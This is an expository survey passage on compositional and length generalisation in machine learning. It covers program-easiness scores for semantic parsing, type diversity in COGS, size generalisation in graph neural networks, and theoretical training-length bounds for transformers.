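Compound divergence describes a whole test set, so it can't predict which questions a model will get wrong. Bogin and colleagues set out to predict this for each question. They first checked that some questions are harder than others, whichever model answers them.

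They used four models, the base and large versions of T5 and BART. These are transformers that had already trained on large amounts of general text. Bogin and colleagues trained them further on splits of several datasets:

- COVR has artificial statements and questions about animals in a picture.
- Overnight covers several subjects, such as basketball statistics, in both an artificial wording and a natural one by human paraphrasers.
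- Schema2QA has artificial questions about people.
- ATIS has natural questions about flights.

No test program appeared in the training data. The COVR splits held out chosen pairs of grammar rules. The splits for the other datasets replaced names and numbers in the programs with placeholders and held out some of the resulting templates.

Average accuracy was 85–88% on COVR but only 24–28% on the natural version of Overnight. In each dataset, the four models were either all right or all wrong on 75–87% of the questions. If each model's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, this would have happened on only 16–57% of them.

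Bogin and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends mostly on the question and the training set. But all four models are transformers with similar preparation, so their agreement could also reflect a shared weakness. In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the decoder with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and its errors followed much the same pattern, except on Schema2QA. This only partly addresses the concern, because the encoder was still a transformer.

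### Scoring the easiness of a program

Bogin and colleagues turn the program's tree, in which each function is the parent of its arguments, into a graph. They add links between neighbouring arguments of the same function (siblings) and an extra node for the top of the program.

The smallest local structures are pairs of linked symbols. A three-symbol structure can be a parent, child and grandchild, three consecutive siblings, or a parent with two neighbouring children. Four-symbol structures extend the same patterns. A grandparent and grandchild without the symbol between them do not form a local structure, because they are not linked.

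An unseen structure may not be hard if the training data contains a similar one. Two structures can be similar only if they have the same shape and differ in at most one symbol. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. If one symbol differs, the structures' similarity equals the similarity of the two differing symbols, which depends on which other symbols they appear with in the training programs.

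In the paper's example, the symbols are "exists" and "most". Both have occurred under the parents "and" and "or", so their parent overlap is 100%. They have had two different children between them and share one, "find", so their child overlap is 50%. The average is 75%. The full calculation also compares left and right siblings in the same way, and skips any kind of neighbour that neither symbol has.

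The easiness of a program p is then

easiness(p) = min over s in p of ( max over t in training of sim(s, t) )

where s is a local structure in the program and t is one in the training set. For each structure in the program, one looks for its closest match in training. The structure with the worst match sets the score for the whole program, on the assumption that one hard joint is enough to spoil the output.

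The formula is easy to work out for lock(window), using pairs only. The program has two pairs, top–lock and lock–window. The first occurs in training, in "lock door", so its best match is 1. The second does not, and its possible matches are the following:

- Open–window and close–window differ from it in the verb. "Lock" and "open" both stand at the top, which gives 1. "Lock" has had only "door" as a child, while "open" has had both "door" and "window", which gives 1/2. The average is 3/4, and "close" gives the same result.
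- Lock–door differs from it in the object. "Door" has had three parents and "window" has had two of those three, which gives 2/3. Neither has children.

The best match for lock–window is therefore 3/4, and the easiness of the program is the smaller of 1 and 3/4, which is 0.75.

Suppose instead that the training set contained only "lock door", "open window" and "close window". "Lock" and "open" would then share no child, and their similarity would fall to 1/2. "Door" and "window" would share no parent, and their similarity would be zero. The easiness would drop to 0.5. The same pair is missing in both cases, but the smaller training set gives less reason to think that "lock" behaves like the other verbs.

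### How well the score predicts errors

Bogin and colleagues counted a program as easy if most of the four models got it right, and left out the few ties. They then used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well different scores separate easy programs from hard ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen easy program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen hard one. An uninformative score has an AUC of about 50%.

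| Dataset | Pairs | Up to three symbols | Up to four symbols | Neighbours in the flat string | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 49.7 |
| Overnight, artificial wording | 84.6 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| Overnight, natural wording | 67.9 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Schema2QA | 78.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 43.4 |
| ATIS | 75.8 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 47.4 |

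Program length predicts almost nothing. The flat-string column gives the results of applying the same formula to symbols that are adjacent in the written program. These predictions are worse than the graph's on every dataset, which is surprising because the models read and write programs as flat strings. Parent-child links matter more for the prediction than sibling links.

Similarity matters mainly in COVR. Treating every unseen pair as equally hard lowers the AUC for pairs from 93.3 to 85.1 on COVR but hardly changes it on the other datasets. Bogin and colleagues suggest that this is because the COVR splits often leave some of a group of similar symbols in training and hold out the rest.

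The best size of local structure differs between datasets, and there is no rule for choosing it in advance. The prediction is also weakest for naturally worded questions. The score is calculated from the program alone, so it doesn't account for ambiguous questions or unusual phrases. The marking may also reject some correct programs, because Bogin and colleagues corrected for the most common cause, conditions in a different order, but not for rarer ones. Finally, the score can help explain errors on a test set but can't be used to predict errors on a new question, because calculating it requires the correct program.

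Averaging the score over a split's programs gives a way to rank whole splits. Bogin and colleagues compared this average with a version of compound divergence from *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), which finds combinations in the programs and so works on questions written by people. Across 124 splits of COVR, the average easiness of pairs correlated with accuracy at 0.79, compared with 0.36 for compound divergence. Across 50 splits of Overnight, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.60.

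The position of the first error in an output gives more direct evidence. In one COVR example, the correct program represents the statement that either one number is greater than another or there is a dog. It joins "or" to "exists", a pair that never occurred in training. All four models wrote the long first half correctly, then failed where "exists" should have come. One wrote "there", another wrote the fragment "ists", and the other two wrote the names of other functions.

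Bogin and colleagues examined all the wrong outputs for programs with an unseen pair. In COVR, the first error was at the second symbol of such a pair in 76.5% of these outputs. Most first errors were elsewhere in the output for ATIS, Schema2QA and Overnight, where the shares were 45.1%, 31.8% and 28.4%.

### Making gaps and filling them

Programs with unseen pairs might be hard for some other reason, such as being unusual in general, so Bogin and colleagues created gaps deliberately. They picked a pair and held out every program containing it or a similar pair, while making sure each individual symbol still appeared in training. They kept only the splits that were hard according to their score.

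| Split | COVR | Overnight, artificial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Random templates held out | 94.6% | 54.2% |
| A pair and all similar pairs held out | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| Half of these similar pairs kept in training | 92.6% | 38.6% |

In COVR, holding out the whole group of similar parent-child pairs cut accuracy from 94.6% to 19.7%, while leaving half of the group in training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. So in this dataset an unseen pair does little harm as long as the models have seen others like it. However, the 19.7% average comes from only four splits, and the standard deviation across splits and models was about 35 points.

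The remedy reverses this procedure to choose a training set from a larger pool of examples. The method repeatedly picks a local structure that the training set lacks, then adds a random example that contains it. Once no structure is missing, it picks structures at random. It doesn't use the test set. On COVR, ATIS and Schema2QA, this gave higher accuracy than random selection, or about the same, for nearly every training-set size. The method can't add a structure that no example in the pool contains.

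### Variety of structures

Bogin and colleagues' results suggest that a training set can prepare a model for a combination without containing it. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) later tested a similar idea on the structural cases of COGS. Many researchers had taken failures on these cases as evidence of a weakness in transformers.

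They noticed that COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a name ("Alice"), a simple noun ("a cat"), and a noun with a prepositional phrase ("a cat on a mat"). They call the number of ways to build a given type of phrase its type diversity. They hypothesize that transformers find new words easier than new structures because the training data contain many words but few structures.

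*ReCOGS* (2023) had instead attributed the failure to incidental details of the logical formulas. COGS numbers the variables in a formula by the position of the word in the sentence. Since phrases like "on the plate" never follow the subject in training, the variables with the lowest numbers never have a location attached, and a model can learn this as if it were a rule. In one test, *ReCOGS* added phrases like "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects ("A man painting the spaceship froze"), and accuracy on subjects like "the cake on the table" rose from 0% to 24.7%.

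Moisio and colleagues' models scored 32.0% when these phrases were added to both subjects and objects, and 0.2% when they were added to subjects alone. Numbering and word order don't seem to be the whole explanation, since adding the phrases to subjects should then have been enough. Shared contexts, the basis of Bogin and colleagues' similarity measure, would account for the difference. When "painting the spaceship" occurs only in subjects and "on the plate" only in objects, the two phrases never share a position, and the data contain no evidence that they are interchangeable.

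Moisio and colleagues then added more kinds of phrase, one after another, to a version of COGS with a slightly simpler output format. No training set contained a subject with a prepositional phrase in it. The table gives the accuracy on sentences with such subjects, averaged over 12 training runs.

| Training set (each row includes the additions above it) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase | 1.7% |
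| "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| "eating a bone" in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The additions also made the training set larger, so the first row includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds. Accuracy without these extra sentences was 2.1%, so they did not help. New verb tenses add nothing to noun phrases, and the small rise in that row is well within the variation between runs. That variation was large throughout, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses.

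This result doesn't fit neatly into either kind of failure. More data of the same kind did not remove the problem, as expected of a structural failure. But more varied data mostly removed it, even without the missing examples.

In a second experiment, Moisio and colleagues compared how well models generalize to new words and to new structures. They made 120 training sets based on SCAN, varying the number of invented verbs, invented patterns for combining a verb with a direction, and invented patterns for combining whole phrases. The models were tested on longer commands containing one verb or pattern that they had seen in only a single short command. They scored around 0–3% when the training set had few invented items of the relevant kind, and reached 60–90% when it had many more. New structures were not clearly harder than new words.

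Other kinds of variety sometimes reduced accuracy. With 90 added verbs, accuracy on the new verb fell from 93% to 76% as the number of verb–direction patterns grew. The training sets were all about the same size, so sets with more patterns had fewer examples of each.

Compound divergence is misleading in these experiments. It was highest for the training sets with the most variety, which also gave the best accuracy. Keysers and colleagues had found the opposite, that accuracy falls as divergence rises. Suppose training and test sets contain the same combinations in the same proportions. Adding combinations that never occur in the test until they make up half of the training set halves each p in the formula's sum and raises the divergence from 0 to about 0.07, although every combination in the test still occurs in training. Compound divergence therefore rises both when the training set lacks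 combinations found in the test and when it contains extra ones, but only the missing combinations make the test harder.

Researchers also disagree about whether the structural cases are fair. Moisio and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal by Geiger and others that a training set is fair if it shows every step of the computation with every kind of input that the step will receive in the test. This resembles the condition in Li's theorem. The training set does not meet this requirement for subjects like "the cake on the table", because it never shows how to combine such a phrase with a verb that follows it. Moisio and colleagues consider the requirement sufficient for fairness but not necessary, since people readily understand long subjects of a form they have never met. They do agree that two of the three structural cases, those with deeper nesting, are practically impossible for these models,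 because they require variable names that never occurred in training. Those cases therefore test new parts as well as new combinations.

SLOG, the successor to COGS, adds 17 structural categories, including relative clauses and questions. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls it the current standard test of this kind. Moisio and colleagues left out three categories that require unseen variable names and one that their models already solved. On the rest, more varied training data and a simpler output format raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one category with nested relative clauses rose from near zero to about 80%, but accuracy on the category with relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8% when they added new kinds of noun phrase. They used small transformers with one group of settings per experiment, and they do not claim that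 enough variety would bring perfect accuracy.

### Scores of pretrained language models

Language models trained on large amounts of text do much better on some of these tests, though that text may have included some of the held-out combinations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They first trained both models in the usual way, to reproduce the correct output one symbol at a time. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight complete answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely.

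| Test | Usual training | With reinforcement learning | Best original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 79–81% | 81–84% | 19% |
| COGS | 81–82% | 83–84% | 35% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 12–18% | 23% | 21% |

The last column lists the scores from 2017 to 2020, and the reinforcement-learning column lists each model's score under the better of two reward schemes. The rise on CFQ is large. The COGS score is harder to interpret because 18 of the 21 kinds of combination are lexical. A model that got all of those right and every structural case wrong would score 86%, so a model could score 84% without getting any new structures right. On longer SCAN commands, the two models did about as well as the small recurrent networks of 2017. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger current models may do better.

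Fu and Liu also found that, after the usual training, the models often made errors by responding to a new combination with a structure common in the training data. Reinforcement learning mostly improved their first answer. When the models were allowed many attempts at each question, both kinds of training did about equally well. In many of these cases, then, the model could already produce the correct output but gave a higher probability to a more familiar one.

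## Graphs and strings larger than those in training

The long commands in SCAN were hard partly because they contained combinations of phrases that short commands lacked. Larger graphs can likewise contain local structures that smaller ones lack. If every node is connected to about half of the others, each has four or five neighbors in a 10-node graph and about fifty in a 100-node graph. A model trained only on the small graphs has had no training examples of nodes with fifty neighbors.

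Not every graph changes like this as it grows. A carbon atom normally forms at most four bonds, however large the molecule. But in random graphs where each pair of nodes is linked with the same fixed probability, the average degree (the number of neighbours a node has) rises in proportion to the graph's size. In preferential-attachment graphs, a common model of social networks, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so the highest degree keeps rising. Yehudai and colleagues argue that this change in local structure matters more than size itself.

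### What a graph network can tell apart

Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node's vector by a step known as message passing:

new vector = σ(A × own vector + B × sum of neighbours' vectors + b)

Training sets the matrices A and B and the vector b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. To answer a question about the whole graph, the network adds up the final vectors of all nodes and computes its answer from the total.

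Yehudai and colleagues define d-patterns to describe exactly what information reaches a node. A node's 0-pattern is its initial label, such as the type of atom. Its d-pattern consists of its own (d−1)-pattern and the number of its neighbours with each (d−1)-pattern. If all nodes start with the same label, a node's 1-pattern is its degree.

For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all know each other, and Dan knows only Cleo.

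| Node | 1-pattern | 2-pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | degree 2 | degree 2; one neighbour of degree 2, one of degree 3 |
| Ben | degree 2 | degree 2; one neighbour of degree 2, one of degree 3 |
| Cleo | degree 3 | degree 3; two neighbours of degree 2, one of degree 1 |
| Dan | degree 1 | degree 1; one neighbour of degree 3 |

A network with d layers gives the same output for two nodes with the same d-pattern, so it cannot distinguish Ann from Ben. The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, nodes with the same label have the same vector. Suppose after d−1 layers, a node's vector depends only on its (d−1)-pattern. The next layer uses the node's own vector and the sum of its neighbours' vectors, and the node's d-pattern determines both.

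A d-pattern leaves out some of the structure of a node's neighbourhood. In a ring of six people who each know the two beside them, everyone has two neighbours, who have two neighbours each, and so on. The same is true of two separate groups of three in which everyone knows the other two, so no graph neural network of this type can distinguish the ring from the two triangles.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove that, for any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some network with d+2 layers produces exactly those outputs. A network's outputs on the patterns in its training data therefore need not constrain its outputs on other patterns.

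### Perfect on small graphs, wrong on large ones

Suppose Eve joins the group of four and knows everyone. Cleo and Eve now have degree 4, which is impossible in a group of four, so two of the five people have a new 1-pattern. All five have a new 2-pattern, because everyone now knows someone of degree 4. More nodes have unfamiliar patterns when the patterns extend further from each node.

A graph network can easily count the links in a graph. One layer can find each node's degree, and the sum of the degrees counts every link twice, so the network halves it. For the group of five, the degrees are 3, 3, 4, 2 and 4, which add up to 16, so the network correctly counts 8 links. But another network could output the degree for nodes with up to three neighbours and 1,000 for nodes with four. It would be right on every group of up to four people, but would report 1,004 links in the group of five.

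The general theorem covers any task on whole graphs that a d-layer network can solve correctly at every size. If the distributions of small and large graphs each contain finitely many different graphs, and every large graph contains at least one d-pattern that never occurs in the small ones, then some network with at most d+3 layers is correct on all the small graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on all the large ones. The proof gives each node an extra output, which is 0 for patterns found in the small graphs and 1 for the others. The sum of these outputs is 0 on every small graph and at least 1 on every large one, so multiplying it by a huge number makes the answers wrong only for large graphs.

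A second theorem, about predictions for single nodes, covers patterns that are rare in small graphs as well as absent ones. If nodes with more than 20 neighbours make up 0.9% of nodes in small graphs and 60% in large graphs, then some network is wrong on less than 1% of nodes in the small graphs but at least 60% in the large ones. The arithmetic is the same as in the density-ratio bounds.

These theorems prove only that bad networks exist. Yehudai and colleagues prove that training leads to one in a much simpler case, where a one-layer network without a nonlinear function learns to count links. Its prediction has the form

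c × (number of nodes) + 2w × (number of links)

The correct rule has c = 0 and w = 1/2. Suppose that all the training graphs, whatever their size, have twice as many links as nodes. The rule with c = 1 and w = 1/4 then fits them just as well. For 10 nodes and 20 links, it gives 10 + 10 = 20, which is correct, but for 20 nodes and 80 links, it gives 60 instead of 80. Infinitely many rules fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training method, moves to the one nearest its random starting point, which has zero probability of being the correct rule.

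Adding larger graphs with the same ratio of links to nodes does not help. Penalising large squared parameters, a common way to favour simple solutions, does not help either. Of all the rules that fit, the one with the smallest squared parameters predicts about 76 links for the graph with 80. Adding graphs with different ratios does solve the problem, because only the correct rule fits them all. This is not guaranteed for deeper networks with nonlinear functions, so Yehudai and colleagues tested those experimentally.

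### What training finds in practice

They trained three-layer networks on random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, with a 30% chance of a link between each pair of nodes, and tested them on graphs of 100 nodes. Keeping the chance at 30% roughly doubled the average degree, while lowering it to 15% kept the degree about the same. The networks had to count links, predict degrees, and imitate another network with random parameters. The imitation task ensures that a correct solution exists for graphs of every size.

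| Task | Test loss when degrees double | Test loss when degrees stay similar |
|---|---|---|
| Counting links | 1,800,000 | 5.1 |
| Predicting each node's degree | 348 | 0.0012 |
| Imitating a network, one output per graph | 18,000 | 0.04 |
| Imitating a network, one output per node | 3,500 | 0.02 |

A loss of 0 is perfect. All the networks did well on new graphs of the same size as those in training. The figures in the middle column vary between runs by more than their averages, so their exact values are unreliable. The contrast with the last column is still clear, because both columns come from graphs of 100 nodes.

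In another test, Yehudai and colleagues used graphs of 100 nodes and varied the chance of a link between two nodes from 5% to 50%. The loss was lowest at 15%, where the degrees matched those in training. Networks trained on large graphs also failed on small ones, and did worse as the difference in size grew. Both results suggest that the failures come from unfamiliar neighbourhoods rather than from large graphs being harder.

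Adding layers made the failures worse. In the task of finding the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, going from one layer to three raised the loss from 402 to 2,325 when the graphs became denser, but only from 96 to 119 when the degrees stayed similar. This fits the example of Eve, whose arrival changed more 2-patterns than 1-patterns.

Results on real graphs are less clear-cut. Yehudai and colleagues used seven datasets from biology and social networks, training on the smallest half of the graphs in each and testing on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. On three social-network datasets, small and large graphs had almost no 2-patterns in common. But on two molecular datasets, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points even though the patterns were similar. In those datasets, 62% of the small graphs belong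 to one class and only about 20% of the large ones do, so the difference in class proportions may account for some of the drop.

### Using large graphs without answers

Large graphs are often available without correct answers, so Yehudai and colleagues gave their networks a preliminary task that needs no answers. For each node, the network had to predict how many nodes of each label are one step away, two steps away, and so on, counting a node once for each path that leads to it. They trained the network on this task with small and large graphs, froze its parameters, and then trained a final part on small graphs with known answers.

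This self-supervised training raised average accuracy on the large real graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%. In one of the imitation tasks, it cut the loss from about 30,000 to 809. On link counting, the loss was 1.9 million with or without it. A network can learn to represent a new neighbourhood without learning to map it to the correct answer.

Training on a single large graph labelled with its correct link count helped far more, reducing the loss from 1.9 million to 679 without any preliminary task. Ten such graphs reduced it to 43. In this experiment, at least, most of the error came from missing examples, and adding very few of them removed it.

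*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines which properties of two graphs make a fixed model's outputs differ. It treats each graph as a sample from a graphon, a function that gives the strength of the link between any two kinds of node. Its bound on the difference is the sum of three errors, multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. Two are sampling errors, one for each graph, and each roughly halves when its graph has four times as many nodes. The third is the mismatch between the two graphons, which remains however large the graphs are.

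This sounds more optimistic than Yehudai and colleagues' results, since the same generator produces random graphs with a fixed chance of a link at every size. The results differ because Zhu and colleagues divide each link's strength by the number of nodes, so a node's input stays about the same when the graph and the degrees both double. But a network that only takes averages can't count links, because it can't distinguish a small graph from a large one with the same proportions.

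Their experiments also show a drawback of training on large graphs. They trained models to recognise which of eight generators had produced a graph, dividing a fixed total of 100,000 nodes among training graphs of 128 to 1,024 nodes. As more of this total went to large graphs, the error on unseen graphs of 2,048 nodes soon fell close to zero, but there were fewer small graphs to learn from, and errors on those rose. Adding larger, artificial graphs to real datasets gave mixed results. On COLLAB, a standard graph dataset, adding 1% reduced the error from 43.8% to 40.7%, while adding 5% raised it to 47.5%.

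### When the answer lies further away

A larger graph can cause errors even if no node gains a neighbour. Suppose people sit in a ring, each holding a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and each must report the sum of all the numbers within k seats, scaled to have variance 1. A network with five layers can use only the numbers within five seats, so it can be exactly right if k is 5. If k grows to 20 as the ring gets larger, the network can use only 11 of the 41 numbers, and its average squared error is at least 30/41, or about 0.73. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

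Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, prove that this kind of limit applies to any network with a fixed number of layers, including one trained further on larger graphs. They address this by applying the same learned layer more times on larger graphs. This extends the network's reach without adding parameters, but it helps only if the layer has learned a step that remains correct when repeated.

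The experiments used graphs whose average degree stayed constant, so the main change was how far information had to travel. The training graphs had 100 to 200 nodes and the test graphs 1,000 to 20,000. When training used only the final answer, the best number of repetitions on large graphs stayed at the number used in training, and further repetitions increased the error. When training also used the correct result of every intermediate step, the best number rose with the number the task required, but not always far enough. Because each repetition added a small error, the best number on the most demanding task stopped at about 2.5 times the training number, though the true computation was ten times as long.

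Wang and colleagues also trained networks to place components on computer chips. They pretrained the networks on designs with up to 500 components, trained them further on designs with 500 to 1,000, and tested them on designs with 2,400 to 2,800. The average placement error was 7.54 for a network of fixed depth and 5.30 for one that repeated its layer. The repeating network's error was 1.11 on designs with 400 to 600 components, so it still lost much of its accuracy as the designs grew. It repeated its layer only twice, so this was a modest test of the method.

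Wang and colleagues describe a stronger result for finding shortest paths. In 2025, Nerem and others gave conditions under which training leads a graph network to learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In this algorithm, each node repeatedly updates its distance from the start, using its neighbours' distances and the lengths of the links to them. The network then works on graphs of any size. The conditions include a penalty that drives unneeded parameters to zero, which removes many of the other rules that would also fit small graphs.

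### Long strings and short substitutes

Length generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Each symbol in a string has at most two neighbours, however long the string is, and a string of a million a's and b's contains at most four kinds of adjacent pair. But a transformer's attention allows each position to draw on all earlier ones, so a longer string can still produce totals and distances that did not occur in training.

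Whether a model generalizes to longer strings can depend on the lengths used in training. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite a 2021 experiment on addition by Nogueira and others. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers could generalize to 60-digit ones. The models are old and small, but the results suggest that reaching some minimum training length can matter more than the number of parameters.

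*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives such a minimum with a "simulation argument". Let f be the learned transformer and g a transformer that computes the correct answer, and suppose their outputs differ by at most ε on every string of up to N symbols. The next step is to find, for any longer string x, a string z of at most N symbols such that f(z) is within ε of f(x) and g(z) is within ε of g(x). If such a z exists, f(x) is within 3ε of the correct answer g(x), because f(z) and g(z) also differ by at most ε.

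For example, one of their test tasks uses strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, and the answer depends on

(number of 0s − number of 1s) / (number of 0s + number of 1s)

The answer is 1/2 for both a string with 1,500 zeros, 500 ones and 1,000 twos and a string with three zeros, one one and two twos. The symbols occur in the same proportions in both strings, so a transformer that uses only the last symbol and an average over all symbols, ignoring position, gives both the same output if they end in the same symbol. A short string can only approximate the proportions of most long strings, and a more precise answer requires a longer substitute.

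For one-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues prove that a training length proportional to the larger of the following two quantities is enough:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε²

- ε is the permitted error.
- L measures the size of the transformers' parameters, and so how sharply their outputs can react to a change in proportions.
- s is the number of different symbols.
- Δ is the number of positions after which the position signals repeat.
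- τ is the distance over which a transformer can use relative position.
- p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and the next one.

If the second quantity is larger, halving the permitted error quadruples the guaranteed length, and doubling the number of symbols multiplies it by 64. These lengths are upper limits, and training may succeed with much shorter strings. Izzo and colleagues leave open whether the gap γ matters in practice or only in their proof.

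With two layers, matching the overall proportions is no longer enough, because the second layer can depend on which short runs of symbols occurred and on the proportions when they occurred. Izzo and colleagues therefore build the substitute from randomly chosen blocks of the long string, which keeps most of the runs intact. The substitute's required length can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's parameters.

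The argument assumes that the learned transformer is correct on every short string, or on average over short strings that resemble the long ones. If the short strings do not resemble the long ones, for instance because the two use different sets of symbols, no guarantee is possible.

In the experiments, the error rose with the length of the test strings and then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer, and at a higher value for tasks that are harder according to the theory. In one such task, the model had to predict the next symbol from what had followed earlier occurrences of the last k symbols, and the error rose with both k and the number of different symbols. The experiments support the direction of these effects but do not test the exact formula.

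### C-RASP and the missing bound

Izzo and colleagues' results cover transformers with one or two layers and certain restrictions. Yang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language, to ask whether a similar bound exists more generally.

A C-RASP program decides whether to accept a string. At each position, it can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add or subtract such counts, compare the result with a fixed number, and combine comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". For example, a program can check that brackets match and never nest more than four deep by requiring that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. This program has depth two because checking a condition on counts at every position requires a second layer of counting.

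Transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention recognise exactly the sets of strings that C-RASP programs recognise, and the number of layers corresponds to the program's depth. Huang and others proved in 2025 that an idealised learner eventually generalises to all lengths on any task with a C-RASP program, but they did not determine how long the training strings have to be.

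Suppose a learner knows that some program of at most c symbols gives the right answers, and has the right answer for every string of length up to N. To guarantee correct answers on longer strings, N must be large enough that all such programs that fit the data also agree on those strings. Some N is always enough, because there are only finitely many programs of this size. But Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient N from c, even for programs of depth two. The required length therefore grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, including 2^c.

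The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve a problem known to be unsolvable. If one could compute N, one could find out whether a program accepts at least one string by trying every string up to length N. A program can represent an equation in whole numbers by using the number of x's in a string as the value of x. For x × y = z, it can require a run of x's followed by one block per y, each with as many z's as there are x's. The string "xx zzy zzy zzy" represents 2 × 3 = 6. (The actual construction adds marker symbols so that the program can compare the blocks by counting.) Joining such pieces gives a program that accepts some string exactly when a system of equations has a solution. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system.

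By contrast, fixed-precision transformers, which also round inside attention, can count only up to a limit. Their required training length is at most exponential in the size of the transformer, and Yang and colleagues prove that this bound can't be much improved. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly one million a's is very short, because the number takes 20 binary digits. To distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing, a learner needs a string of a million symbols.

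Neither result shows that ordinary tasks need such long strings. The bounds cover every program of a given size, including programs that encode unsolved equations, and they require the learner to be right on strings of every length. For any single task, such as deciding whether a string contains more a's than b's, the necessary length is a fixed number that may be small. Chen and others showed in 2025 that for one-layer programs, a length proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program is enough.

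The results are also consistent with Izzo and colleagues' bound for two-layer transformers. The transformers covered by that bound can't change their output abruptly when the proportions of symbols change slightly, whereas a C-RASP program can accept a string with equal numbers of a's and b's and reject one with a single extra a. That extra symbol matters however long the string is, so no short string with similar proportions can substitute for a long one.

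Yang and colleagues suggest that their theorem gives one reason why transformers in experiments generalise from, say, 50 symbols to 150 but fail at greater lengths. This may be true for some tasks, but where short strings provably suffice, the failure must have another cause, such as the training method.

### A few long strings instead of many short ones

A real training set contains only a sample of the strings up to a given length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) examines how many strings a fixed-precision transformer needs and how long they should be. Its main results concern transformers without position signals.

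Suppose the learned transformer and the correct one run on the same string. In transformers of this kind, once a symbol has affected the stored results of earlier positions, nothing can remove its effect. The pair therefore never returns to an earlier state, and it can change state at most C times. Once a string brings the pair to its last state, reading more symbols changes nothing, so that string is informative about all longer strings.

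If each symbol is equally likely to be any of s possibilities, the chance that the next symbol causes a change is at least 1/s until the last state. Henry and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error rate on long strings is at most a constant divided by N × q. Here N is the number of training strings, and q is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, where K is the string length and each try succeeds with probability 1/s. For two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives the following:

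| String length K | q | Strings needed (relative) | Total symbols needed (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 600. Doubling the length again hardly helps. If strings are shorter than 10 symbols, q is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. In general, if the total number of symbols is fixed, it is best to make each string about s × C symbols long.

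In one experiment by Henry and colleagues, transformers had to decide whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. Strings of fewer than 15 letters never do. A random string of exactly 15 letters does about three times in a million, and one of 50 letters about 60% of the time. A training set of short strings therefore has almost no examples with the answer "yes", and adding more short strings supplies very few. When the trained models were tested on strings five times as long as those in training, using longer training strings often improved accuracy more than using a larger number of short ones. The researchers found the same pattern in tasks about alternating blocks of letters and about which letters had followed which.

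More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them, but the size of the model being trained made little difference. Henry and colleagues' theory partly accounts for this. It assumes a learner that tries random parameter settings until one fits the data. Such a learner tends to find simple functions first, because many settings of a large model compute the same simple function. Ordinary training works differently, and the theory still overstates the effect of model size. The constants in its bounds are also too large to predict how many strings a real model would need.

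Henry and colleagues extend the bounds to transformers that limit some attention to the last few positions. The output of such a model can depend on particular runs of adjacent symbols, which are the local structures of a string. With two layers, a window of one earlier position and an alphabet of four letters, the guaranteed chance of a change at each step falls from 1/4 to 1/64. This is the chance that three random letters form one particular run. That run will often be missing from a short training string but will almost always appear in a string of several hundred letters.

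## Two-step lookups: which unseen combinations a transformer can infer

Gaps can also occur when every input has the same short length. Chang and colleagues study inputs of only three symbols, each of which calls for two lookups in a row. The first lookup uses the first two symbols, and the second uses the result of the first together with the third symbol:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

For example, a question might consist of "Anna", "boss" and "birthplace". The first lookup gives Anna's boss, Maria, and the second gives Maria's birthplace, Oslo. The training data contain only the question and the final answer, so Maria's name never appears.

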